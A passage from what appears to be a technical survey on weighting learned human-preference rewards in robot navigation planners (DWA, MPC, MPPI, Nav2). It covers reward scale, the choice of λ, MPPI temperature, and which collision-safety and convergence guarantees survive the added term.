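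In a sum, the size of the scores matters too. Suppose a DWA planner with λ = 0.2 has two candidates left at a doorway:

| Candidate | Hand-engineered cost | Learned reward | Total cost | Total cost if rewards are 10% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.960 | 0.956 |
| Give way | 1.15 | 0.9 | 0.970 | 0.952 |

With the original rewards the robot goes first, and with the larger ones it gives way. This change doesn't show up in the usual accuracy test, because the model assigns giving way the higher reward in both cases, and the predicted probability that giving way is preferred rises only from 67% to 68%. The robot's choice flips when λ times the difference in reward equals the difference in hand-engineered cost, which here is at λ = 0.15/0.7, or about 0.214.

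### What the comparisons leave open

The scores have no fixed zero point, which is harmless if the planner gives each candidate a single score. If the planner instead adds up a reward at every step, this is harmless only when all its plans have the same number of steps, because a constant bonus per step favours longer plans.

The scale is a more serious problem. The Bradley–Terry formula can be written with an extra number β that describes how consistently people choose:

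P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (h(A) − h(B))))

The data only determine the product of β and the scores. Training normally sets β to 1, so more consistent annotators produce larger score differences. Suppose 88% of people who watch two videos on a large screen prefer the robot that waits, but 73% of people who watch them on a phone do. The two options' scores will differ by 2 points in a model trained on the first group and by 1 point in a model trained on the second. Both groups may care equally about waiting, with the second making more mistakes. At the same λ, the first model would still have twice as much influence on the robot.

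If the labels contain no noise, nothing in the data limits the scale. A pair that the model ranks correctly by 5 points adds 0.0067 to the training loss, and a gap of 10 points lowers this to 0.00005. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by spreading the scores further apart. Several of the functions Krupa and colleagues trained fitted all their training pairs, so their scale must have depended on the small penalty on large parameters and on when the optimiser stopped. HALO's rankings also come from a formula, so one point of its reward doesn't measure how strongly people agree.

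Another gap appears when every comparison is between actions in the same situation, as in HALO. The Plackett–Luce loss doesn't change if the model adds one number to all 25 scores for one image and a different number to all the scores for another. In DWA this is harmless, because all the candidates start from the current image. It can change the result when a planner sums rewards over several steps, as in this two-step example:

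| Plan | Reward now | Reward at the next position | Sum | Sum if the side passage gets 0.5 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, into the hall | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Turn, into the side passage | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The extra 0.5 applies to every action in the side passage, so it is consistent with all the rankings, but it changes the best plan. Comparing whole trajectories from the same start removes most of this ambiguity because the data then include plans that pass through different places. The remaining offset depends on the starting state, which all the planner's candidates share, so it does not change how they rank against each other.

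Seneviratne and colleagues summed HALO's rewards over time when they trained a network to drive the robot directly. The robot usually reached its goal, so the offsets can't have been very harmful there.

### Reading λ as an exchange rate

The weight λ sets how much one point of reward counts against the other costs. With the weights in HALO's planner, one point is worth 1 m of distance to the goal, or 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees) of heading error. If retraining doubled the scores and λ stayed the same, a one-point difference would become a two-point difference, worth 2 m or 23 degrees.

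People could supply this exchange rate themselves if they compared options that differ in both politeness and progress. The preference model would then include the hand-engineered cost J:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · (J(A) − J(B)) − (h(A) − h(B))))

Training would fit the scores h together with β, the number of points people would give up to save one unit of J. The planner should therefore use λ = 1/β. If the annotators were twice as consistent, both h and β would double, and λh would stay the same. The method needs pairs in which the polite option ranges from slightly slower to much slower. The network that computes h must also have no access to the quantities in J, or h could include part of J.

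This would also prevent double counting. People who watch a robot wait at a door can see how long it waits, so their choices may already allow for the delay. If so, a planner that adds its own progress cost penalizes the delay twice. β can't be estimated from HALO's labels, because the annotators never weighed politeness against progress.

The more common method is to try several values of λ and keep the one that works best on held-out runs. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 90% one with reasonable confidence takes about 60 runs per value, so testing five values takes about 300. Success rate is an incomplete measure, since a robot can reach its goal without a collision and still be rude. People could compare the runs instead, but that would take more human time.

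An engineer can first narrow the range of λ without driving the robot. For each recorded planning cycle, the engineer can calculate the λ at which the planner would choose differently, such as 0.214 at the doorway. These thresholds show how many decisions a given λ would change, and the engineer can review those decisions before the robot acts on any of them.

A tuned λ is specific to one trained model. Seneviratne and colleagues found that some saved versions of their model were better outdoors and others were better at avoiding people indoors. They could see these tendencies only by testing the robot. A new version's output may also be on a different scale, so the engineer should at least recalculate the thresholds after retraining.

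Badly chosen weights already cause problems with hand-written costs. Nav2's documentation warns that a poorly tuned obstacle critic can make the robot wobble as it pursues slightly lower-cost trajectories. If the critic's weight is too high relative to the one that rewards progress, the robot may not move from free space into an area with even a small cost. A learned term could cause the same behaviour, which would be harder to diagnose because nobody can read the term's formula.

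### Fixing the scale during training

Krupa and colleagues restricted the scale of their function by requiring the first diagonal entry of their state matrix to be at least 1. This lower bound stops the whole function from shrinking towards zero and helps the numerical solver, but the function can still grow.

Fixing the weight at exactly 1 would remove the freedom in scale, but all the other weights would then be measured relative to it. If people hardly care about the quantity it multiplies, the other weights become very large. With β also held at 1, the model could no longer represent how consistent people are. In an additive planner, someone would still have to choose λ.

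HALO uses three auxiliary losses, which training adds to the Plackett–Luce loss. The one with the largest weight, 2.0, is a diversity loss. For two actions whose commands differ by a distance d and whose rewards differ by r (both taken as positive), it equals

max(0, d − r/c) + max(0, c·r − d)

where c is a constant. If c is below 1, the loss is zero as long as r lies between c·d and d/c. With c = 0.5, for example, two turning rates 0.4 rad/s apart should have rewards that differ by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

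In the earlier DWA example with HALO's weights, a turn of 0.4 rad/s needed 4 points more than driving straight. The diversity loss would penalize that difference unless c were 0.1 or less (assuming the loss measures distance in m/s and rad/s). Seneviratne and colleagues don't report the value of c, so it's unclear whether the loss penalizes the differences the planner needs in order to swerve.

The diversity loss ties the size of a preference to the difference between two commands, but how much people care about that difference depends on the situation. Slowing by 0.1 m/s matters a great deal when a child steps in front of the robot and hardly at all in an empty hall, yet the loss requires the same range of reward differences in both cases. It also penalizes the model for giving equal scores to a left turn and a right turn that are equally good.

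The second auxiliary loss, with a weight of 0.01, penalizes large scores. This pulls each image's scores towards zero, which also limits the offset between images. If this loss alone determined the offset, a dangerous scene would get the same average reward as a safe one, and the summed rewards would not steer a planner away from dangerous places.

The third loss, weighted 0.05, pulls each score towards a target and penalizes large errors especially heavily. If the targets are the preference scores described earlier, the 25 targets for an image add up to HALO's scene factor. Their average is then between 0.04 and 0.20 in a safe scene and between −0.04 and −0.008 in a dangerous one. The safe and dangerous averages differ by at most 0.24 points, which at λ = 1/5 is worth 24 cm of distance to the goal, a very small penalty for entering a dangerous scene. The reversed order of the negative targets,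 noted earlier, would also make this loss conflict with the ranking in dangerous scenes.

HALO's final scale depends on the balance between these losses and the Plackett–Luce loss, which favors ever larger gaps. Changing the weight of any of these losses, or stopping training at a different time, can change the effect of λ = 1/5 on the robot.

### Clipping and normalising the scores

The planner can also limit the scores while the robot drives. If it clips every reward to between −1 and 1, then at λ = 0.2 the learned term can change the comparison between two candidates by at most 0.4. This limit is also useful for the convergence conditions in the next section.

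Clipping loses information about the extremes. If brushing past an adult scores −3 and driving at a child scores −8, both become −1 and the learned term no longer distinguishes them. A smooth function such as tanh keeps the order but puts these two scores within 0.005 of each other. Both methods also make the result depend on where the scores' zero point lies. If a retrained model adds 10 to all its scores, every candidate may reach the upper limit, and the learned term has no effect. The planner should subtract a reference value, such as the score for continuing at the present velocity, before limiting the scores.

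Another option is to rescale the rewards in each planning cycle so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. This removes both the unknown offset and the unknown scale, but it inflates trivial differences. In an empty corridor, the rewards may run from 0.500 to 0.503. After rescaling, that 0.003 difference counts as much as the difference between stopping for a pedestrian and hitting them. At λ = 0.2, it would be worth a metre of distance to the goal in HALO's planner.

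Rescaling also makes the choice between two candidates depend on a third. With only the two doorway candidates, going first has a rescaled reward of 0 and giving way has 1. Their total costs are 1.00 and 0.95, so the robot gives way. Adding a bad candidate with a reward of −6 and a hand-engineered cost of 1.50 raises the rescaled reward for going first to 0.90, while giving way stays at 1. The total costs are now 0.82 and 0.95, so the robot goes first. The bad candidate's total is too high for it to be chosen, but it shrinks the difference between the other two rescaled rewards from 1 to 0.10. DWA's set of candidates shifts in every cycle and MPPI draws its rollouts at random, so the robot could keep switching between going first and giving way.

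One of Nav2's obstacle critics (*obstacles_critic.cpp*) avoids this. It subtracts the lowest clearance penalty among the rollouts, then divides by the number of points in a rollout, which is the same in every cycle. A learned critic could instead divide by the typical spread of rewards in a fixed set of recorded scenes. Small differences would then stay small, but developers would have to remeasure the divisor after each retraining.

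### Letting a policy set the weights

A single weight may not suit every place the robot goes. *Adaptive Social Force Window Planner with Reinforcement Learning* (Martini, Ostuni and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a neural network to adjust the weights as the robot drives. The planner is a version of DWA with costs for obstacles, speed, distance, heading and social behaviour. The social cost comes from a hand-written model in which people and obstacles exert repulsive forces, but the same method could adjust the λ of a learned term.

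Twice a second, the network receives the positions and velocities of up to four people, the goal's direction and distance, 36 LiDAR readings and its previous weights, and outputs five new weights. The social weight can range from 0.5 to 3.0, while the version tuned by a human expert uses 2.0. The team tested the learned version, the expert-tuned version and a planner without the social cost in 12 simulated situations, with ten runs each. The table gives the success rates in four of these situations and the average over all 12.

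| Test | No social cost | Fixed weights | Weights set by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 6 | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| 7 | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 12 | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Average of all 12 | 46% | 68% | 88% |

(The paper prints averages of 59%, 77% and 89%, which don't match its own rows.)

The fixed social cost raised the success rate from 0 to 90% in test 7 and lowered it from 90 to 40% in test 12. Martini and colleagues explain that a high social cost can make the robot get stuck in cluttered places. These results are good evidence against relying on one weight everywhere, even one an expert has tuned.

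With the network adapting its weights, the planner succeeded more often partly by putting more pressure on people, so its higher success rate doesn't mean that it was more polite. "Social work", a measure of the modeled forces between the robot and pedestrians, was higher per step with the adaptive weights than with the fixed ones in nine of the 11 tests that both planners completed at least once. The adaptive planner also drove faster on average.

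The method also moves the weighting problem from the planner to the network's training reward, whose coefficients the team chose by hand, including 10 for progress, 2.5 for social work and a penalty of 400 for a collision. The ratio of the social weight to the obstacle weight can vary between 1/6 and 6, so the robot's behaviour is harder to predict than with fixed weights. Six of the 12 tests took place in the simulated world where the network had trained, and the team did not test the method on a real robot.

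### Scale and temperature in MPPI

Multiplying all the costs by 10 has no effect on DWA, because the cheapest candidate stays the cheapest. In MPPI it changes the motion. A rollout's share is proportional to exp(−S/τ), and for any positive number k,

exp(−kS/τ) = exp(−S/(τ/k))

Multiplying the total cost by k therefore has the same effect as dividing the temperature by k. In the earlier example with three rollouts, multiplying all the costs by 10 raises the lowest-cost rollout's share from 73% to more than 99.99%. The robot then turns at 0.20 rad/s instead of 0.25 rad/s.

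A large learned term can have a similar effect. If it spreads the costs far apart, a few rollouts receive nearly all the weight, and the command depends more on which random samples the planner drew. Raising the temperature would correct this but also weaken the influence of the hand-engineered cost. A rollout that costs 0.3 more than another gets 37% of the other's weight at a temperature of 0.3, and 90% at a temperature of 3. An engineer who adds a learned critic to MPPI should therefore check λ and the temperature together.

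In Nav2, multiplying the critics' weights by 10 is exactly equivalent to dividing the temperature by 10 only if the parameter gamma is also multiplied by 10. Nav2's *optimizer.cpp* adds another term to the critics' costs before it calculates the shares. Gamma scales this term, which depends on the planned velocities and the random noise. At the default settings and a planned speed of 0.5 m/s, the term typically varies by about 0.3 between rollouts, as much as the temperature.

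### What a learned term must outweigh in Nav2

Nav2's manual lists a collision cost of 1,000,000 for its cost critic, and a "critical cost" of 300 for each point of a rollout that comes too close to an obstacle. Neither number reaches the sum unchanged. Nav2's *cost_critic.cpp* multiplies both by the critic's weight, 3.81, then divides by 254 (to bring costmap values into the same range as the other critics) and by the number of points it checks. With 56 steps and every second one checked, there are 28 points, so the multiplier is

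3.81 / 254 / 28 = 0.000536

The next table shows what the critic adds and how much more reward a rollout would need to cancel it at λ = 0.2.

| Event | Value in the manual | Added to the rollout's cost | Extra reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point too close | 300 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| All 28 points too close | 300 each | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Collision | 1,000,000 | 536 | 2,680 |

The collision penalty in the sum is thus about 536, not the million mentioned earlier. That is still enough to exclude the rollout unless another term offsets it. The penalty for a point close to an obstacle is much smaller. At λ = 1, a reward difference of 0.16 cancels it, which corresponds to a preference of only 54% to 46% in the Bradley–Terry model. A learned term of ordinary size can therefore easily move the robot closer to walls, but only a very large one could make it collide.

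Such a large term could arise by accident. Nav2's cost critic averages over the points of a rollout, but a learned critic might add up its scores for all 56 states. With a weight of 5, the default for Nav2's path-following critic, an average difference of 1.9 points per state would then cancel the collision penalty. A further cost difference of 0.9 would give the colliding rollout 95% of the weight in a comparison with one safe rollout. Averaging the learned scores instead would raise the difference needed to cancel the penalty to 107 points.

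Other settings change the collision penalty too. Lowering the cost critic's weight from 3.81 to 1, so that the robot will pass closer to furniture, also lowers the penalty from 536 to 141. Doubling the number of steps in the horizon halves the penalty. Anyone who adds a learned critic should recalculate the penalty after such changes.

Nav2's alternative obstacle critic uses a very different scale. It multiplies a collision cost of 100,000 by a weight of 20 and doesn't divide by the number of points, so a collision adds 2,000,000. A point 5 cm from a collision adds 1.0, about six times as much as in the cost critic. A learned term that is safe with one of these critics may behave quite differently with the other.

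### A human cost with a weight of one million

A weight means little without the temperature and the other costs. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (Mundane, 2026) gives the cost of coming near people a weight of 1,000,000 at a temperature of 1,000, which is equivalent to a weight of 300 at Nav2's temperature of 0.3. This human cost is a hand-written formula, but the effect of a learned term's weight would depend on the temperature and the other costs in the same way.

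The formula places a smooth bump of height 1 around each pedestrian's predicted position, extending further in front of the person than to the sides or behind. A robot that occupies the predicted position for one step adds 1,000,000 to the rollout's cost, or 1,000 temperature units. Nav2's collision penalty is about 1,800 temperature units, so this soft cost discourages a rollout almost as strongly as a collision does.

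The weight also lets distant people affect the planner's choice of rollout. With Mundane's goal weights, a rollout that brings the robot 1 m closer to a goal 10 m away lowers the cost by 20,000, one fiftieth of the penalty for occupying a person's position for one step. A single step about 1.7 m to the side of a pedestrian, or 4.8 m in front of someone walking at 1 m/s, cancels this reduction.

Mundane tested the planner in 300 simulated corridor scenes with one, four or seven pedestrians. The planner had no collisions but ran out of time in 7%, 22% and 59% of the scenes respectively. A version of MPPI that treated people as stationary obstacles never ran out of time but collided in 22%, 71% and 82% of the scenes. The two planners differed in their predictions and their human cost, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight. The new planner also received the pedestrians' exact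 positions and velocities, and information about whether they would walk straight or in a circle.

Mundane attributes the timeouts to giving predicted risks too much weight and suggests lowering the human weight when no rollout has a low cost. That might get the robot moving again, but it would make the planner least careful about people in the densest crowds. Enforcing a separate minimum distance to people would make the change safer. Mundane kept the weights fixed in all 300 scenes and reports no results for other values, so it is unclear whether a smaller weight would have avoided the timeouts without causing collisions.

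## Which safety and stability guarantees survive the added term

A learned term changes only how the planner ranks the permitted motions. Guarantees that depend only on which motions are permitted, such as DWA's collision avoidance and MPC's constraint satisfaction, therefore survive any learned term, however large or badly trained. Convergence to the goal depends on the ranking, so a learned term can break it.

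### What the proofs about DWA cover

Mitsch and colleagues proved DWA's collision avoidance with KeYmaera, a program for proofs about machines that combine digital control with continuous motion. In each control cycle of their basic model, the robot can brake as hard as possible, stay where it is if it has already stopped, or choose a new arc and accelerate. It may accelerate only if every obstacle is farther away than its stopping distance, allowing for the reaction delay. For the example robot at 0.6 m/s, this distance was 0.62 m. They proved that a robot following these rules from a standstill never hits a stationary obstacle.

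Mitsch and colleagues left DWA's scoring step, including its cost function, out of their model and proved that every arc passed to that step is safe. The theorem therefore holds whether the planner chooses among those arcs by a hand-written cost, by a learned reward or at random, and even if the reward model always favours the most dangerous arc.

For moving obstacles, they proved a property called passive safety: the robot never collides while it is moving, although someone may still walk into it after it has stopped. An obstacle may move in any direction and turn at any time, as long as it stays below a known top speed V. The robot then needs a distance greater than

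v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1) · (A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

where, as before, v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration and ε its reaction delay. If pedestrians walk at up to 1.4 m/s, the example robot needs 2.86 m. The increase of 2.24 m is the distance a pedestrian could cover in the 1.6 seconds that the robot may take to react and stop.

A robot can satisfy this condition and still stop right in someone's path. Passive friendly safety also requires it to leave the other party enough room to stop. This adds V²/(2b_o) + τ·V to the required distance, where τ is the other party's longest reaction time and b_o is their weakest expected braking. The next table assumes τ = 0.5 s and b_o = 2 m/s² for a pedestrian.

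| Guarantee | Assumption about obstacles | Distance needed at 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | They never move | 0.62 m |
| Passive safety | They move at up to 1.4 m/s | 2.86 m |
| Passive friendly safety | They also react and brake as assumed | 4.05 m |
| Passive safety, robot's brakes at half strength | They move at up to 1.4 m/s | 5.31 m |

All these results assume that the robot knows where the obstacles are, that its brakes deliver at least the stated deceleration and that its control cycle never takes longer than ε. Some errors are easy to include. If the robot's estimate of its own position can be wrong by 10 cm, the required distance grows by 10 cm. (The paper's table of distances for moving obstacles repeats the values for stationary ones. For a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 m/s, it prints 0.61 m where the formula gives 1.70 m, so engineers should use the formula.)

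A learned term can still undermine the guarantee by taking too long to compute. If scoring the candidates lengthens the cycle from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the distance required for passive safety grows from 2.86 to 4.17 m. A planner that still uses 2.86 m no longer guarantees passive safety, even if the scores are perfect. The planner therefore needs a time limit on scoring, after which it ranks the candidates without the learned term.

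The basic rule also leaves fewer candidates than necessary for the learned term to rank, because it assumes maximum acceleration for every new arc. A refined theorem lets the rule use each candidate's own acceleration. At 0.6 m/s, a candidate that accelerates fully needs 2.86 m of clearance, one that holds its speed needs 2.44 m and one that brakes fully needs 2.04 m. With a pedestrian 2.5 m away, the basic rule forces the robot to brake hard. The refined rule also allows it to hold its speed on any of several arcs, and the planner can use the learned term to choose the most polite one.

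### Soft clearance and unseen obstacles

None of these theorems applies to a planner that treats clearance only as a soft cost, because a large enough reward can outweigh that cost. Clipping the reward limits how much clearance the planner will give up, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot can stop in time. HALO's planner has no obstacle cost, so it has even less protection.

The proofs cover only obstacles that the robot has detected. If the LiDAR misses a glass wall, the braking test can't stop the robot from driving into it. HALO's runs in the glass hallway suggest that a camera-based learned term may help. A planner with both the braking test and such a term might collide less often than one with the test alone, although the same theorem covers both. Adding the detected glass to the costmap would be safer still, because the braking test would then apply to it.

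Cameras also have a limited field of view. Mitsch and colleagues address this with passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for obstacles it could see when it chose its arc. In return, the robot must be able to stop before it leaves the area it saw. On an arc of radius r with a field of view of γ radians, γ·r must therefore exceed the robot's stopping distance, including its reaction delay. With a 90-degree camera and a stopping distance of 0.62 m, the radius must be more than 0.39 m, which limits the turning rate at 0.6 m/s to about 1.5 rad/s. HALO's planner sometimes turned back into an obstacle that had left the image, and a rule like this could prevent that.

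### Why MPC keeps its constraints

MPC can guarantee that the robot will always have a permitted plan. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) sets out the usual conditions. Every plan must end in a terminal set, a set of states in which a simple backup controller can keep the robot forever without violating a constraint. For a wheeled robot among stationary obstacles, the terminal set could contain every state in which the robot is stationary and clear of obstacles, and the backup controller would keep the wheels still.

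Suppose the robot has planned speeds of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 m/s for the next five steps. When it replans after the first step, it can keep the remaining four speeds and add a step in which the backup controller holds it still. This shifted plan satisfies all the constraints because the old plan and the backup controller both satisfy them. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the controller is recursively feasible, meaning that it always has a plan that satisfies the constraints.

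The argument for constraint satisfaction uses the constraints, the terminal set and the motion model but not the cost, so it holds for any learned term and any λ. Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, rely on the same fact for safety filters, which satisfy their constraints under any objective but need an additional bound to guarantee stability.

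The solver must still return a feasible plan before the next command is due. A learned term that makes the problem non-convex can slow the solver down or trap it in a poor local minimum. A poor minimum doesn't endanger the constraints, since any feasible plan satisfies them. A missed deadline need not endanger them either, if the planner stores the shifted plan and follows it whenever the solver doesn't return a new one in time.

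The guarantee also requires an accurate motion model and constraints that don't change unexpectedly. If a pedestrian steps into the planned path, the shifted plan may violate the new constraints. This weakness exists with or without a learned term.

Designers can easily lose the terminal set while working on the objective. Krupa and colleagues include one in their general formulation. El Hasnaouy and colleagues omit it for simplicity because their subject is learning the cost. Anyone who puts such a controller on a robot would have to restore the terminal set or guarantee recursive feasibility another way. Nav2's MPPI planner has no terminal set, and averaging permitted rollouts can produce a forbidden trajectory, so the planner has no guarantee of recursive feasibility for the learned term to preserve.

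### Why convergence depends on the cost

A robot that always has a permitted plan may still never reach its goal. The standard proof that it does also requires two conditions on the cost. The stage cost ℓ must be zero at the goal and grow with distance from it. In the terminal set, each step under the backup controller must reduce the terminal cost by at least that step's stage cost. Standing still away from the goal violates the second condition, because the stage cost is positive while the terminal cost stays the same. A proof of convergence therefore needs a narrower terminal set, such as the goal itself.

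Let V(x) be the cost of the cheapest permitted plan from state x. The proof then has three steps:

1. The planner selects the cheapest plan, which costs V(x), and the robot executes its first command. That step has a stage cost of ℓ(x).
2. The shifted plan no longer includes this stage cost. It gains one step under the backup controller, whose stage cost is at most the resulting saving in terminal cost. The shifted plan therefore costs at most V(x) − ℓ(x).
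3. The cheapest plan from the new state costs no more than the shifted plan, so V has fallen by at least ℓ(x).

V can't fall below zero, so the stage costs over the whole drive can't add up to more than the cost of the first plan. If the first plan costs 30 and the stage cost is the squared distance to the goal in metres, the robot can spend at most 30 steps a metre or more from the goal. Because the total is bounded, the stage cost must approach zero, and so the robot approaches the goal.

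The learned term breaks the first step of this proof. The planner minimises the original cost plus the learned term, so the plan it selects may cost more than V(x) under the original cost. Applying the proof to the total cost doesn't help, because the total stage cost may be lowest away from the goal, and the terminal cost doesn't account for the learned term at the step added to the shifted plan.

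One can still limit the damage. Let J be the original cost of a plan and H the sum of its learned scores over N steps, and suppose that each score lies in a range of width Δ. Let p be the plan that the planner selects and p* the plan with the lowest original cost. Because p has the lowest total,

J(p) + λH(p) ≤ J(p*) + λH(p*)

and therefore

J(p) − J(p*) ≤ λ · (H(p*) − H(p)) ≤ λNΔ

The selected plan is at most λNΔ worse than the best one on the original cost. Putting this into the proof gives

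V(next state) ≤ V(x) + λNΔ − ℓ(x)

V is guaranteed to decrease only where the stage cost exceeds λNΔ. With λ = 0.2, N = 20 and Δ = 1, this threshold is 4. If the stage cost is the squared distance to the goal in metres, the proof guarantees progress only while the robot is more than 2 m away.

| Settings | λNΔ | Progress certain beyond |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2, 20 steps, scores from 0 to 1 | 4 | 2.0 m |
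| Same, but scores from −1 to 1 | 8 | 2.8 m |
| Same as the first row, but λ = 0.05 | 1 | 1.0 m |
| Same as the first row, but scores averaged over the plan | 0.2 | 0.45 m |

Without clipping or some other limit on the network's output, Δ is unknown and there is no such distance at all.

### What research on suboptimal plans adds

The same condition appears in research on controllers that settle for less than the best plan. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, study neural networks that imitate an MPC solver. Their theorem applies whatever the reason for the extra cost. If every plan is feasible and costs at most β more than the best one, the robot ends up within

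√(β·b / (a·q))

of the goal. Here the stage cost is at least q times the squared distance to the goal, and the cost of the best plan lies between a and b times the squared distance. (This b has nothing to do with braking.)

With β = λNΔ = 4 and q = 1, the formula gives 2 m only if a and b are equal. If the best plan costs between 2 and 8 times the squared distance, depending on where the robot is, it gives 4 m. The radius is larger because the robot can leave the 2 m circle after entering it, since V may rise from one step to the next inside the circle. A robot that is close to its goal but behind a wall can also have the same V as one that is farther away with a clear path, so it may move outwards without V rising.

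By the same theorem, the robot converges fully if the extra cost shrinks fast enough near the goal, staying below η times the squared distance for some η smaller than q. A planner could meet this condition by reducing the weight λ as the robot approaches. With 20 steps and scores from 0 to 1, setting λ to d²/40 at a distance of d metres, but never above 0.2, gives η = 0.5. λ is then 0.1 at 2 m and about 0.006 at 0.5 m. The drawback is that the robot follows people's preferences less closely near its destination, where people may be waiting for it.

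All of this assumes that the solver finds the plan with the lowest total cost. If a non-convex learned term traps it in a local minimum, the plan may be more than λNΔ worse, and someone would have to measure the actual gap, which is difficult. Wang, Margellos and Cannon developed a sampling method that bounds the gap for a chosen share of starting states with a chosen level of confidence. They point out that this doesn't by itself establish stability, because the theorem needs the bound to hold for every state in the region.

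### Stopping short and circling

The robot can get stuck close to the 2 m limit, because a learned term can make it wait forever. Suppose it is 1.8 m from its goal, and waiting one step before setting off adds 1.8² = 3.24 to the original cost. The model gives a score of 1 per step to every plan that sets off now and 0 per step to a plan that waits first, perhaps because someone is standing nearby. Over 20 steps at λ = 0.2, waiting lowers the learned cost by 4, more than the 3.24 it adds, so the robot waits. If the next camera image leads to the same scores, it waits again. Each plan ends at the goal, but the robot executes only the first step, which is to wait. At 2.1 m, waiting would add 4.41 to the original cost, so the robot would set off.

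The limit is much tighter if the learned score is a fixed function of the robot's state and command. The shifted plan then keeps all its learned scores except the first and gains one new score, which adds at most λΔ to the total cost. If each new plan is at least as good as the shifted one, the long-run average stage cost can't exceed λΔ. With the same numbers this limit is 0.2, so the robot must keep returning to within about 45 cm of the goal. A fixed learned map of a building therefore threatens convergence much less than a model whose scores change with every image.

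The robot can still stop short by that distance. Suppose its goal is at a reception desk, and the learned map gives a score of 1 to every position less than 40 cm from the goal and 0 to the rest. Standing at the goal costs 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 per step. Standing 40 cm away costs 0.4² = 0.16, so the robot stops there. A terminal constraint that makes every plan end at the goal doesn't prevent this. If the robot can cover the last 40 cm in one step, the lowest-cost plan stays put for 19 steps and moves to the goal in the last one. Each replanning puts that move 20 steps away again, so the robot never makes it.

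Control engineers have studied this behaviour in economic MPC, where the cost is something like energy or money instead of distance from a chosen target. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (2019) describes a condition, strict dissipativity, under which the controlled system converges to the steady state with the lowest cost. In the example, that steady state is 40 cm from the desk, so the controller is stable but doesn't reach the goal the engineer specified.

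Strict dissipativity requires a storage function, which assigns a number to every state. Each step's cost, plus the storage at its start and minus the storage at its end, must be higher than the cost of resting at the best steady state, except at that steady state. The storage terms cancel around any closed loop, so no loop can have a lower average cost than resting there.

Without this property, the robot may never settle. Suppose every stationary robot in the training videos was blocking someone, and the model learned to score standing still as 1 and moving as 0. At λ = 0.2, resting at the goal costs 0.2 per step. Driving back and forth between two points 10 cm on either side of the goal costs 0.1² = 0.01 per step, so the robot keeps moving. An observer would probably suspect a faulty motor controller, although the planner is minimising its cost correctly.

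*Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that, for costs that don't depend on the state, the system converges to a set of best steady states, though it may first move away from that set. Checking dissipativity for a neural network cost would mean finding a storage function that works for every state and command the robot could encounter.

### Freezing

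DWA never guaranteed convergence to the goal, as the cases Ögren and Leonard considered show. A learned term can make failures to reach the goal more common, because stopping always passes the braking test and the term may favor stopping over moving.

In the MPC examples, the cost of waiting grows with the square of the distance to the goal, so a bounded learned term can't hold the robot back when it is far away. HALO's planner instead uses plain distance with a weight of 1/5, so each metre of progress lowers the cost by the same amount wherever the robot is. For a robot at rest, setting off at 0.1 m/s lowers the goal cost by 0.02 over the 1-second simulation but adds 0.1 for the change of command. The total cost is therefore 0.08 lower if the robot stays put, and the learned reward has to favour moving by 0.4 points to overcome this, whether the goal is 3 m away or 300 m. The robot did drive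 in Seneviratne and colleagues' tests, so the reward presumably made up this difference, unless the costs use other units.

Strict safety conditions can keep a robot from moving even without a learned term. Under the basic rule for passive safety, the example robot may drive no faster than 0.13 m/s when someone who could walk at 1.4 m/s is 1 m away. If the person is within 0.58 m, it must not start moving. Mitsch and colleagues calculate similar limits for a doorway with obstacles 0.25 m away. A robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 seconds can pass at up to 0.61 m/s if the obstacles are stationary, but only 0.12 m/s if they could move at 1 m/s. In a crowd, a planner may have few permitted motions besides standing still, and a learned term that penalizes closeness to people can make it reject those too.

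Mitsch and colleagues note that a controller which never moves would be trivially safe, so they also proved theorems about progress. These show that a robot can reach a waypoint on a straight, empty lane, and that it can get across an intersection if the crossing obstacle keeps moving at some minimum speed and so can't block the way forever. The safety theorems hold for every choice, including those made with a learned term. The progress theorems show only that some sequence of choices succeeds, so they don't guarantee that the planner will make those choices.

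One of their theorems does guarantee arrival at a waypoint by a deadline, whatever the robot chooses. The deadline must be longer than

(V_g − v)/A + D/V_g + V_g/b + ε

where V_g is the permitted approach speed and D is the distance to the edge of the goal region. For the example robot, starting from rest 5 m away with an approach speed of 0.5 m/s, this comes to 12.2 seconds. But the theorem achieves this by leaving the robot almost no choice: it must accelerate fully whenever it can do so without overshooting. A learned term that could slow the robot down for a pedestrian would violate that rule, and the deadline would no longer hold.

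## Constraints, filters and final checks around the planner

Engineers can limit a learned term's effect on the robot by restricting which commands reach the wheels, without proving anything about the term itself. They can apply these safeguards before the model ranks the candidates, during the optimisation or on the finished command. The options differ in how cautious they make the robot and how much computing time they need.

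### Filtering before scoring

DWA removes inadmissible velocities before it scores the rest, and filtering before scoring has also worked on public roads. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington et al., 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner that drove a car autonomously through heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. In a typical scene, it generates 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, with accelerations from −5 to 1.5 m/s². A hand-written filter removes the unsafe ones, and a neural network scores the others. The team trained and tested the network on about 556 hours of expert driving. The network's score replaces the hand-engineered cost entirely, so there is no λ to choose.

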